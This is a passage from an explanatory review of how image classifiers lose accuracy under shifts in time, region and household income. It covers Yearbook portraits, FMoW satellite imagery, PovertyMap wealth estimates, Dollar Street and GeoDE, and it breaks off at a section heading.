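| Convolutional | 80.3% | 16.7 | 87.1% | −5.3 |
| Residual | 82.0% | 16.2 | 88.0% | −1.4 |
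| Fully connected | 70.0% | 12.4 | 79.0% | −4.8 |
| Vision transformer | 70.7% | 20.3 | 73.7% | −5.9 |
| Frozen pretrained | 67.2% | 21.4 | 70.6% | −4.4 |

With training up to 1944, the frozen networks lost more accuracy than the convolutional ones, the reverse of the overall result. CLIP fell from 94.3% to 69.9%. The frozen networks' accuracy may have decayed little overall partly because they had learned almost nothing in the early years. After training on 1905 alone, eight of the nine scored exactly 50% on that year's held-out portraits, so they had no accuracy above chance to lose. These results don't show how well the pretrained networks would do after fine-tuning.

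Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that model size also complicates the comparison. The medium and large fully connected networks lost 12.7 and 12.2 points, about as much as the small convolutional network, which lost 12.3. Only one fully connected network, a weak one, showed the small decay that stands out in the comparison.

Holzinger and Colletti support their explanation with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction. As the training data grew from 1950 to 1970, the large convolutional network's map narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes, while the fully connected network's stayed spread over the whole frame. This suggests that the convolutional network relies on finer details. The maps don't show whether those details changed more over the decades than hair or clothing did, and the study didn't isolate the cues responsible for the errors.

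### Slow adaptation or harder years

After training up to 1978, most models did better on later portraits than on portraits from 1978 itself, which suggests that some years are harder than others. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose a way to separate this difficulty from a model's failure to keep up. They compare an old model with an "oracle", the same kind of model trained on the year in question. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, the temporal transfer ratio is

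$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

capped at 1. The temporal adaptation score (TAS) is the old model's average accuracy over the next few years divided by the oracle's average accuracy over the same years. If the years are simply harder, both averages fall and the TAS stays near 100%. If only the old model does badly, the TAS falls.

Iovine and colleagues define two further measures, which they apply only to satellite images. The stability horizon is the number of years for which a model keeps at least a chosen share of the oracle's accuracy. The drift horizon is the number of years until the accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold. It doesn't use the oracle, and it counts rises in accuracy as well as falls, so a model that improves on later years could appear to have drifted. The models trained on data up to 1978 improved in this way.

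On Yearbook, a model with standard training averaged 94.7% in its own year and 91.8% over the following years, with a TAS of 96.8%. The drop is far smaller than in Wild-Time's single split because these averages cover many starting years and only a short period after each. The lowest TAS for any year was 73.1%.

The most informative case is around 1970, where one of their models scored about 99% in its own year and 77% on the following years, with a TAS of about 90%. The oracle must therefore have averaged about 77 / 0.9 = 86% on those following years. By this estimate, the model lost 13 of the 22 points because the later years were harder and only 9 because it was out of date.

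In Wild-Time's control, a network trained on all the years scored 94.6% on the later portraits, which implies a much smaller role for difficulty. But the two results cover different years, the Wild-Time network may have trained on some of its test portraits, and an oracle trained on one year may do badly because it has too few examples. The drift matrices offer some independent support for Iovine and colleagues. When trained on portraits up to and including the test year, the best convolutional and residual networks scored over 98% on 1944, but none exceeded 89% on 1978, even though they had more portraits to learn from. Longer hair on boys is an obvious possible cause, but none of these studies tested it.

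A TAS of 90% also sounds better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. With an oracle at 86%, guessing would have a TAS of 58%. The 1970 model kept 27 of the oracle's 36 points above chance, or 75%. Each training method is also compared with its own oracle, so a less accurate method can still have a high TAS. CORAL's average accuracy on later years was 87.5%, about four points below standard training, but its TAS was 96.3%, only half a point below standard training's.

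## Satellite images across regions and years

The Yearbook portraits all come from American high schools, so they differ mainly by year. Satellite images of buildings and land differ by both year and place, and a change in one can increase the effect of the other. WILDS contains two tasks of this kind, in which a model identifies how a piece of land is used or estimates the wealth of a village.

### The land-use task

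The images for the first task, FMoW-WILDS, come from the Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries. Koh and colleagues used 141,696 of them, each with one of 62 labels such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge", and divided them by date.

| Part of the data | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 |
| Validation, familiar years | 2002–2013 | 11,483 |
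| Test, familiar years | 2002–2013 | 11,327 |
| Validation, later years | 2013–2016 | 19,915 |
| Test, later years | 2016–2018 | 22,108 |

All five parts contain images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, so the model trains on every region it is tested on. It does not train on images from the later years. The training and test images show different sites, so a model can't do well by memorizing particular buildings. The main score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

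The images are divided into 62 classes, and no country is reserved for testing, but some later papers get this wrong. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) write that the images cover 62 countries, 17 of which appear only in the test set. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes the split correctly. A reader misled by the error could take a low score to mean that the model fails in parts of the world it has never trained on.

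Koh and colleagues started from a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it with standard training.

| Accuracy | Before 2013 | 2016 and later | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | 26.0 |

The four scores separate the effect of time from the effect of region. The model's average score was 6.7 points lower in the later years. In the training years, the worst region was only 1.4 points below the average. If the two effects were additive, the worst region would have scored about 51.6% in the later years. It scored 19 points lower, so the large drop appears only when the two changes combine.

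To check whether the later images were harder, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018. The new model scored 57.4% on the later test images and 48.6% in its worst region. Training on recent images recovered 16.3 of the 26 points. The rest may be due to harder images or too few recent ones in the training set.

### Why the loss falls on Africa

The worst region was not the same in both periods. It was Europe before 2013 and Africa afterwards.

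| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 and later | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |

Africa had been the second-best region, so its score fell by 36.8 points, much more than the 26-point fall in the worst-region score. Africa's drop also accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other four regions all scored at least 55.4% in the later years, so the average without Africa would have been at least that high.

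This would have been hard to predict from average accuracy. On the validation images from 2013 to 2016, it was 59.5%, compared with 61.2% for the training years, but worst-region accuracy had already fallen from 59.2% to 48.9%.

The small number of African images doesn't fully explain why accuracy there fell by half. Africa and Oceania both have far fewer images than the other regions, but Oceania had the highest accuracy in both periods, and the same model did well on African images from before 2013. With so few images, the model may have learned a narrow version of each class in Africa, but something else must have changed between the two periods.

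African images show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single residential units than images from elsewhere, and Koh and colleagues suggest that this label shift contributes to the drop. But a constant difference between regions can't explain a drop within Africa over time, so the mix of classes in African images would have to have changed. Koh and colleagues found no large change in class mix between the earlier and later images, though they compared the whole dataset, where a change confined to Africa could be hard to see.

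The appearance of a class may also have changed. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa changed more between 2002 and 2018 than other regions did, and that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, but they did not test either hypothesis. They also considered whether a new satellite sensor, WorldView-3, had altered the images after it came into use in 2014. They think other causes are more likely, because accuracy declined gradually and did not drop sharply when the sensor arrived.

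The African images may also come from different countries in the two periods, so part of the apparent effect of time could be an effect of place. Comparing the model's accuracy on the same classes at the same African sites before and after 2013 would help separate these explanations.

### Methods for handling change over time

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO did no better here than on camera traps.

| Training method | Average, before 2013 | Average, 2016 and later | Worst region, 2016 and later |
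|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 57.2% | 50.5% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 57.7% | 50.8% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 59.4% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

Koh and colleagues used years as the groups for Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, so nothing directed the method towards Africa. Using regions might not have helped either, because losses on past data don't show which groups will become difficult later. Before 2013, the standard model did better on African test images than on European ones, so Group DRO would probably have given Africa little extra weight.

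Yao and colleagues reused the images in Wild-Time, training on 2002 to 2015 and testing on 2016 and 2017. Standard training scored 58.1% on years seen in training, 54.1% on the later years, and 46.0% on the worse of those two years. No other method they tested clearly beat it. SWA, the best method on Yearbook, also scored 54.1% on the later years, while LISA scored 52.3% and fine-tuning year by year scored 44.3%.

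Wild-Time pools the regions, so the small fall of four points would hide a failure confined to Africa. It may also hide a difference between the two test years. Yao and colleagues define the average as the unweighted mean over years, so a mean of 54.1% and a low of 46.0% would put the better year at about 62%, above the score for the training years.

Iovine and colleagues asked how much of the loss on these images comes from models being out of date. They trained each model on a single year, which left it with little data. Models trained with the standard method averaged 31.9% on their own year and 25.7% on the following years. Their TAS, the score relative to a model trained on the target year, was 74.6%, compared with 96.8% on Yearbook. This implies that models trained on the target years scored about 34% (25.7 / 0.746), slightly above 31.9%, so there is no sign that the later years were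 harder. The estimate is rough, partly because years with more images produce better models.

Iovine and colleagues found a stability horizon of 4.5 years for standard training, but they counted a model as stable while it kept just 60% of the newer model's accuracy. The drift horizon was about six years for every method, which they interpret as a common limit on how long adaptation works. This apparent limit mostly reflects the length of the follow-up, because they followed each model for at most six years and recorded a 7 if its accuracy had not drifted past the threshold by then. For year-by-year fine-tuning, eight of the ten values are 7.

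### Pretrained models on satellite images

Large pretrained models clearly improved results on camera traps, but CLIP has less of an advantage on satellite images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how scores on familiar and new data relate, found that fine-tuning pretrained networks on FMoW-WILDS raised accuracy on both familiar and later years, following the same linear trend as other models. A linear classifier on CLIP features also stayed close to that trend, whereas CLIP departed from the corresponding trend on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The suggested reason is that CLIP's training images from the web contain many more everyday objects than satellite views.

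Later work improved scores but didn't remove this weakness. *AutoFT* (2024), which learns the training objective, reported the best result on the WILDS leaderboard for FMoW at the time. It used a large CLIP model and averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based methods with only a few labelled images per class. Their accuracy improved, but FMoW remained difficult. The methods were also poor at recognising when a satellite image belonged to none of the classes they had learned, so users can't rely on them to flag unfamiliar kinds of land use.

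*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) again found low zero-shot scores on FMoW and large gains from fine-tuning. Weight averaging worked best with a mix of 90% fine-tuned and 10% original weights, but it still helped less on later images than on images like those used in training, which suggests that the original CLIP model added little. The paper's own method, which uses sparse autoencoders to break features into simpler components, had the highest accuracy in the worst-performing region on later images, though a simpler L2 penalty did equally well on this dataset.

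Pretraining on satellite images could reduce the mismatch with web photographs, but it would also make the test harder to interpret. If the pretraining images run past 2016, the network has already learned what later buildings look like and lacks only their labels. A good score would then show that recent unlabelled images help, but not that a model trained only on past images works on later ones. Testing that would require the pretraining images to date from before 2013 as well.

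### Estimating wealth in new countries

The second task, PovertyMap-WILDS, does hold out whole countries. Its 19,669 images show villages and urban areas in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has seven channels from a Landsat satellite, some of which record light that the eye can't see, and an eighth that records the brightness of lights at night. The label is an asset-wealth index. Survey teams ask households what they own, and principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines the answers into one number.

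Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. They repeated this with five different selections of countries and averaged the results.

The score is the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and surveyed wealth. It is 1 if the two plotted against each other lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Koh and colleagues compute r separately for urban and rural places and take the lower value, because a model can get a good overall correlation largely by telling towns from countryside.

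| Place | Type | Surveyed wealth | Predicted wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rural | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| B | Rural | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| C | Rural | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| D | Rural | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | Urban | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| F | Urban | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| G | Urban | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| H | Urban | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Over all eight places, r is 0.78, but it is 0.6 within the urban places and 0.4 within the rural ones. An agency using these predictions to find the poorest village would choose C, although A and B are both poorer. A model that predicted −0.5 for every rural place and 0.5 for every urban one would still have an overall r of 0.75, although it couldn't rank any two villages.

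The real results follow a similar pattern.

| Training countries | Test countries | Overall r | Urban r | Rural r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | The same countries | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 13 or 14 | New countries | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| All 23, same number of images | The "new" countries | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Moving to new countries lowered the overall correlation by 0.04 and the rural correlation by 0.11. The official score, which takes the lower of the two correlations in each selection of countries before averaging, fell from 0.57 to 0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. In new countries, that share is about 21% for rural places and 61% for all places together.

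The control in the last row of the table used some training images from every country. The rural correlation in the test countries rose to 0.60, so these countries were not especially hard in themselves. But some of that gain may come from neighbouring villages. Koh and colleagues split the images within each training country at random, so training and test images may show some of the same ground, and nearby villages tend to be similarly wealthy. In a new country, the model has neither these nearby images nor any other training images from that country.

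The same visual sign can also indicate different levels of wealth in different countries. In Kenya and Uganda, households with metal roofs are wealthier than those with thatched roofs, but Koh and colleagues point out that metal roofs could indicate poorer households elsewhere. This would be concept shift, since the same image would correspond to a different level of wealth. Crop health is a problematic sign of wealth for a related reason, because it also depends on the climate and on what farmers choose to grow.

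Wealth is harder to predict in rural places, even in countries the model was trained on. Many rural places have almost no light at night, so the eighth channel, which records night-time light, does little to distinguish the poorer ones. Removing it still lowered the rural correlation in new countries by 0.06. Survey organisers also shift the recorded locations to protect privacy, by up to 2 kilometres in urban areas and 10 in rural ones. Each image is about 6.7 kilometres across, so a village whose recorded location is shifted by more than about 4.8 kilometres falls outside its image. Koh and colleagues expect the village to stay in view most of the time, but the larger shifts probably lower the model's scores in rural places.

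The domain generalisation methods didn't help here either. With countries as the source domains, CORAL scored 0.44, IRM 0.43 and Group DRO 0.39, against 0.45 for standard training.

### Using a wealth map where there are no surveys

Governments and aid agencies want wealth maps mainly for places without recent surveys. Koh and colleagues note that most African countries go at least four years between nationally representative surveys of wealth or consumption. Seven had gone more than a decade or had never held one. A model is most likely to lack local training data in these countries, and so to make larger errors, which nobody can measure without a survey.

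The WILDS test can only approximate performance in countries without a survey, because every country in it has one. Unsurveyed countries may differ more from the training countries, for instance because of war or very weak infrastructure, so the model's rural correlation there may be lower than 0.46.

Correlation within a country also doesn't detect a constant error across that country, which matters when dividing aid between countries. If a model overestimates the wealth of every village in a country by 0.5, the correlation there stays the same. Average wealth in the 23 countries ranges only from about −0.4 to 0.8, so this error could make a poor country look better off than most.

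The result from training on all 23 countries suggests spreading a fixed number of survey sites over more countries. That would still take considerable fieldwork, since 10,000 training images over 23 countries is more than 400 places in each. Checking a map takes less fieldwork. With 100 surveyed rural villages, an agency could estimate a correlation of about 0.46 with a standard error of roughly 0.08, and see whether the map is too high or too low for the country as a whole. The villages would have to be chosen at random from all rural areas, because a sample mostly from places near towns would miss the villages where the map is probably least reliable.

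## Household objects across countries and incomes

The wealth model in the previous section was trained on images of African villages, but many models that name everyday objects were first trained on collections with few photographs from Africa or Asia. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated where the pictures came from in ImageNet and Open Images, a set of links to about nine million freely licensed photographs. Neither collection records locations, so the researchers inferred countries from web addresses and accompanying text. This worked for about two million Open Images photographs and a smaller share of ImageNet's.

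| Country | Share of located ImageNet photographs | Share of located Open Images photographs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images photographs with a known location. These photographs may not be typical of the rest, but China and India have about a third of the world's people, so a moderate error in the shares wouldn't change the conclusion that the dataset leans towards North America and Europe. *GeoNet* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for adapting models to other parts of the world, describes COCO as also leaning towards the United States and Britain.

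Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures for various labels from communities they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. A model trained on Open Images was confident about most American bridegrooms and much less consistent about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. These tests covered few classes, and some classes showed little difference between countries. The pictures may also have been too easy, because the people in Hyderabad found theirs through web search and an image classifier filtered those from other countries. Both tools tend to miss pictures that are hard to classify.

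### Six recognition systems on Dollar Street

A better test needs photographs found without a classifier. Gapminder, a non-profit, had photographers visit homes around the world to show how people live on different incomes. The collection, Dollar Street, gives each photograph a label, a country and the household's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Dropping abstract labels such as "most loved item" left 20,455 photographs in 117 classes.

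"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, along with a ResNet-101 trained on public data. Because each system has its own vocabulary, human judges looked at each photograph and decided whether any of the system's five most confident answers matched the Dollar Street label. For soap in a Nepalese home with a monthly income of $288, the answers included "food", "cheese" and "bread". For soap in a British home with a monthly income of $1,890, one system's answers included "soap dispenser".

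Accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems did better on photographs from richer homes. (The paper's introduction says that the error rate was lower for the poorest households, which reverses the result.)

The country figures are less certain than one might expect from the number of photographs. The photographs come from 264 homes in 54 countries, an average of about five homes per country, and those from the same home share lighting, furniture and often a photographer. The judges also all lived in the United States and might have misjudged answers about unfamiliar objects. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought this made very little difference.

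Poor households in Dollar Street are mostly in poor countries, so the accuracy gap between income groups could reflect differences between countries. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income. Each income group had only about 200 photographs, giving a standard error of around three points, so the test is better evidence that income matters within a country than of how large its effect is.

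DeVries and colleagues suggest that the language of data collection contributes to the accuracy gap, in addition to geography. Builders of image collections usually start from a list of English words and search the web for each. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. A collection built from English searches would miss many of the Hindi results, but the researchers didn't measure how much this lowers accuracy.

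### Commissioned photographs in GeoDE

People upload photographs they think are worth sharing, and few upload pictures of everyday objects such as dustbins. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph ordinary objects instead of collecting images from the web. The dataset has 61,940 photographs in 40 classes, spread roughly evenly over Africa, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia, Europe, and Central and South America.

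Each contributor received the name of an object and took up to three new photographs of different examples. The object had to be well lit, unobstructed and in focus, and to fill at least a quarter of the picture. These rules keep several factors roughly constant across regions, including the mix of classes, the lighting and the size of the object. Because the photographs were new, no model existing at the time could have been trained on them.

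Commissioning photographs has its own limits. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that contributors needed a smartphone, which excludes many of the poorest households. Most of the photographs from each region come from three or four countries, and those from Africa come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Each photograph cost about $0.87. Ramaswamy and colleagues also chose classes that were likely to look different around the world, so the gap might be smaller for a random selection of objects.

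The table compares CLIP, tested zero-shot, with a simple classifier trained on 38,353 ImageNet photographs of the same classes. It also includes the same classifier retrained after 29,820 of those photographs were replaced with GeoDE photographs from all six regions. The last row is the geographic disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions.

| Region | CLIP, zero-shot | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE |
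|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Central and South America | 84.4% | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| Geographic disparity | 7.1 points | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |

The first two models both did best in Europe and worst in Africa, with almost the same gap between the two. The relative gap was larger for CLIP, whose error rate was 50% higher in Africa than in Europe, compared with 24% higher for the ImageNet classifier. Income alone can't explain the ranking of regions, because both models did worse on the East Asian photographs, which come mainly from China, Japan and South Korea, than on photographs from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

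Regional differences are much larger for some classes than they are on average. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. Stoves with one or two burners are common in some regions but rare in ImageNet.

To test whether chance could produce such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the photographs of each class into six random groups. For 31 of the 40 classes, the best or worst region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the shuffled scores. If that range applies to one region at a time, each class has six opportunities to fall outside it, and about 11 classes would do so by chance. The observed 31 is far more, and 21 classes also fell outside a 99.9% range.

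Adding GeoDE photographs to the training set halved the disparity, but most of the gain in accuracy had little to do with geography. Accuracy rose by 24 points in Africa and by 20 in Europe, where the ImageNet classifier had already done best. The classifier had probably learned what commissioned photographs look like. To separate this effect from that of geography, Ramaswamy and colleagues added photographs from one region at a time and used Europe as a control. Accuracy rose in Europe each time but rose more in the added region, so training on a region's photographs does help somewhat with that region in particular.

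They also tested the two classifiers on 13 classes in Dollar Street, whose photographs come from a different source. The classifier trained with GeoDE photographs averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 60% for the other, although it did worse on dustbins, medicine and stoves. They don't break this result down by income or country, so it is unclear whether GeoDE photographs help poor households most.

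Another of their experiments shows how much the style of a collection matters even when both collections cover many countries. A classifier trained on 250 Dollar Street photographs did as well on other Dollar Street photographs as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. When tested on GeoDE photographs, a classifier trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street photographs of the shared classes did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE.

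### Texture, lighting and other visible differences

DeVries and colleagues thought, based on examples, that objects in poorer homes look different and appear in different surroundings. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked systematically for the differences that make recognition worse. Ten annotators in Southeast Asia compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical photographs of its class. They marked which of sixteen factors set it apart, such as pose, background, colour, texture, lighting or occlusion (where something hides part of the object).

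Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The main exception was texture, which the annotators marked for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

Gustafson and colleagues then examined the errors of CLIP, whose accuracy (counting an answer as correct if it was among the top five) was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. For each factor they calculated

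$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among the errors as among all photographs, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. In low-income homes, the ratio was 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion and 0.9 for darker lighting. In high-income homes, small object size was the factor most associated with errors, with a ratio of 2.8.

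A factor can have a high ratio and still explain only a minority of the errors. If the 1.7 compares errors in low-income homes with all photographs from those homes, texture was marked in 10.2% × 2.7 = 27.5% of the errors. If the photographs marked for texture had been no harder than the others, the error rate in low-income homes would have been about a fifth lower.

The comparison also depends on which photographs are easy for models to classify. The three typical photographs of each class were usually the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. A photograph that looks different from these is likely to be harder for models to classify, whichever factor the annotators mark.

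Gustafson and colleagues tested texture more directly with a network trained to rely on it less. On low-income photographs marked for texture, its accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. These photographs are roughly a tenth of the low-income set, so the 4.1-point gain adds only about 0.4 points to the low-income average. Relying less on texture seems to help, but most of the gap remains.

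The study found little support for two other explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. The number of training images per class had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.22, which accounts for at most 5% of the variation. However, this second check counts all the images of a class in ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, without separating them by household income, so a class can have thousands of training images and still contain almost none from low-income homes.

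### When the label names a use

Some of these errors may come from how objects are labelled rather than from a failure to recognise them. Dollar Street often labels an object by what the household uses it for, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot that keeps food cool, and one labelled "bed" may show a straw mat. A system that answers "mat" for the second photograph is marked wrong even though it has named the object correctly.

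In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used CLIP to rank all the photographs in Dollar Street by how well they matched each label. If a label had N photographs, they counted how many of those were among the N highest-ranked. Over all labels, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter of the collection. "Toilet paper" is an extreme case, because the label also covers grass, leaves and newspaper. CLIP found 86.5% of the "toilet paper" photographs from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest.

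Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the Dollar Street label on 2,476 photographs, or 18.1%. A second group of annotators, from several continents, then reviewed these photographs. Those from the photograph's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from other regions 46.8%. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in what a word means are not an important source of variation.

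The result suggests that local people and outsiders judge the labels alike, but both groups rejected nearly half of the disputed labels, which would be about 9% of all the annotated photographs. The rejections also fall in the classes with the widest income gaps. Gustafson and colleagues list sofas, toilet paper, living rooms, kitchen sinks and showers as the classes with the largest gaps, and four of these are among the ten classes with the most disputed labels. For toilet paper, the second group rejected 88.4% of the disputed labels.

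This overlap also complicates the findings on texture. In low-income photographs labelled "toilet paper", texture and shape were the factors most associated with errors. A leaf differs from a paper roll in texture and shape mainly because it is a different object.

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the mismatch by describing what objects are used for. GPT-4o wrote a description for each of 270 labels, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. Two other models then looked in each photograph for the object that served this purpose, so the straw mat gets its own name. The researchers corrected 1,458 of these names by hand. Twenty-one people in seven countries checked a sample of the descriptions against photographs and accepted 90%.

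By this method, the label and the object disagreed in 38.25% of photographs, averaged over labels. This is twice the share that human annotators disputed. The figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o made the comparison and any mistake in naming the object could count as a mismatch.

Nwatu and colleagues then repeated the ranking test with the descriptions instead of the labels. This reduced the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. They give no median for the original gap, so it is unclear what share of it the descriptions removed. For CLIP, the descriptions also halved the rate at which the similarity between photograph and text rose with income, from 0.004 to 0.002.

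But CLIP found fewer correct photographs overall when it used the descriptions. If it found 60% of beds in rich homes and 20% in poor ones with the label, but 40% and 20% with the description, the gap would halve without any improvement for poor homes. Some of the 6-point narrowing may have happened this way. The descriptions also produced new mistakes, such as returning plates and cutlery for a description of something that cleans dishes.

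Combining the label with its description gave better results. With a text like "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", the slope was −0.0002, practically flat, so average similarity no longer depended on income. CLIP found clearly more photographs from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones, though it may still find a larger share of the photographs from rich homes than from poor ones. Changing the wording had a large effect without any further training, so the original labels must account for part of the gap.

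### Which kind of shift this is

Label shift is probably the smallest component. GeoDE has nearly the same mix of classes in every region, yet a seven-point disparity remains. Dollar Street is less balanced, and DeVries and colleagues don't report the mix of classes at each income, so label shift may contribute there.

Concept shift could account for much more of the gap in Dollar Street. Charcoal is labeled "toothpaste" in a home in Malawi, where people clean their teeth with it, and "stove" in a home in Togo. The right label depends on how the household uses the charcoal, which can't be determined from the object alone. Suppose that 15% of the labels in the poorest homes and 5% of those in the richest depend on use in this way, and that a system gets all of them wrong but is otherwise equally accurate everywhere. The income gap would be close to the 10 points that DeVries and colleagues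 found. These percentages are invented, but compatible with the roughly 9% of labels that the second group of annotators rejected. Gustafson and colleagues don't report rejected labels by income, so the true contribution could be much smaller.

The strongest evidence for covariate shift comes from GeoDE, where contributors chose an object to fit a given name and a second team checked it. CLIP is about 30 points less accurate on Southeast Asian fences than on European ones, though both are plainly fences. Some names still caused problems. Few contributors sent stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues defined the word as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". CLIP recognised only 37.3% of dustbins, probably in part because "waste container" is a separate class. But such problems should affect a regional comparison less than labels that name a use, so most of GeoDE's seven-point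 regional gap is probably due to covariate shift.

Nobody has measured how much of the error on Dollar Street comes from each type of shift, and the line between covariate shift and concept shift depends on how the labels are defined. If "bed" means anything people sleep on, the straw mat is an unfamiliar-looking bed, and the error is due to covariate shift. If it means a piece of furniture with a frame and a mattress, Dollar Street uses the word differently from the training data, which is concept shift.

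Income and region are also hard to separate. In Gustafson and colleagues' count, Africa supplies 56% of Dollar Street's low-income photographs and 6% of the high-income ones, while Europe supplies no low-income photographs. GeoDE cannot show how much of the Dollar Street gap comes from dark or cluttered rooms, because its instructions excluded such pictures and its smartphone requirement also excluded many of the poorest homes.

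Researchers could separate the effect of naming from that of appearance with fairly little effort by recalculating the income gap using only photographs whose labels both local and outside annotators accept. Disputed labels, such as "bed" for a straw mat, could not explain any gap that remained.

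## Whether better models narrow the geographic gap

Recognition models have improved a great deal since the 2019 tests on Dollar Street, and the gaps between regions might have shrunk too. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) checked this by testing 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. The models ranged from small networks trained only on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned pictures.

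Their first measure is a slope. They plotted each model's accuracy on a benchmark against its accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a straight line,

$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = a + b\,A_{\text{ImageNet}}.$$

The slope b is the number of points gained on the benchmark for each point gained on ImageNet. The second measure, geographic disparity, is accuracy in Europe, the best region, minus accuracy in Africa, the worst.

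| Benchmark | What differs from ImageNet | Slope | R² | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | Homes around the world | 0.53 | 0.93 | 18.9 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | Little, a new test set of the same kind | 1.18 | 0.99 | 37.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 1.37 | 0.75 | 63.0 points |
| ImageNet-Rendition | Art and other renditions | 1.50 | 0.74 | 73.4 points |
| ObjectNet | Unusual poses and backgrounds | 1.46 | 0.90 | 51.8 points |

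The last three are standard robustness tests, and their slopes average 1.44, 2.7 times the slope for Dollar Street. A slope above 1 partly reflects low initial accuracy. If one model scores 50% on ImageNet and 10% on sketches, and a better one scores 80% and 60%, the slope is 50/30, or about 1.7, although the better model still does worse on sketches than on ImageNet. Even so, Dollar Street is the only benchmark in the table on which models gained less than they did on ImageNet. The net improvement on GeoDE was 33.5 points, much closer to the figure for ImageNet-V2.

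### Whether the gap widened

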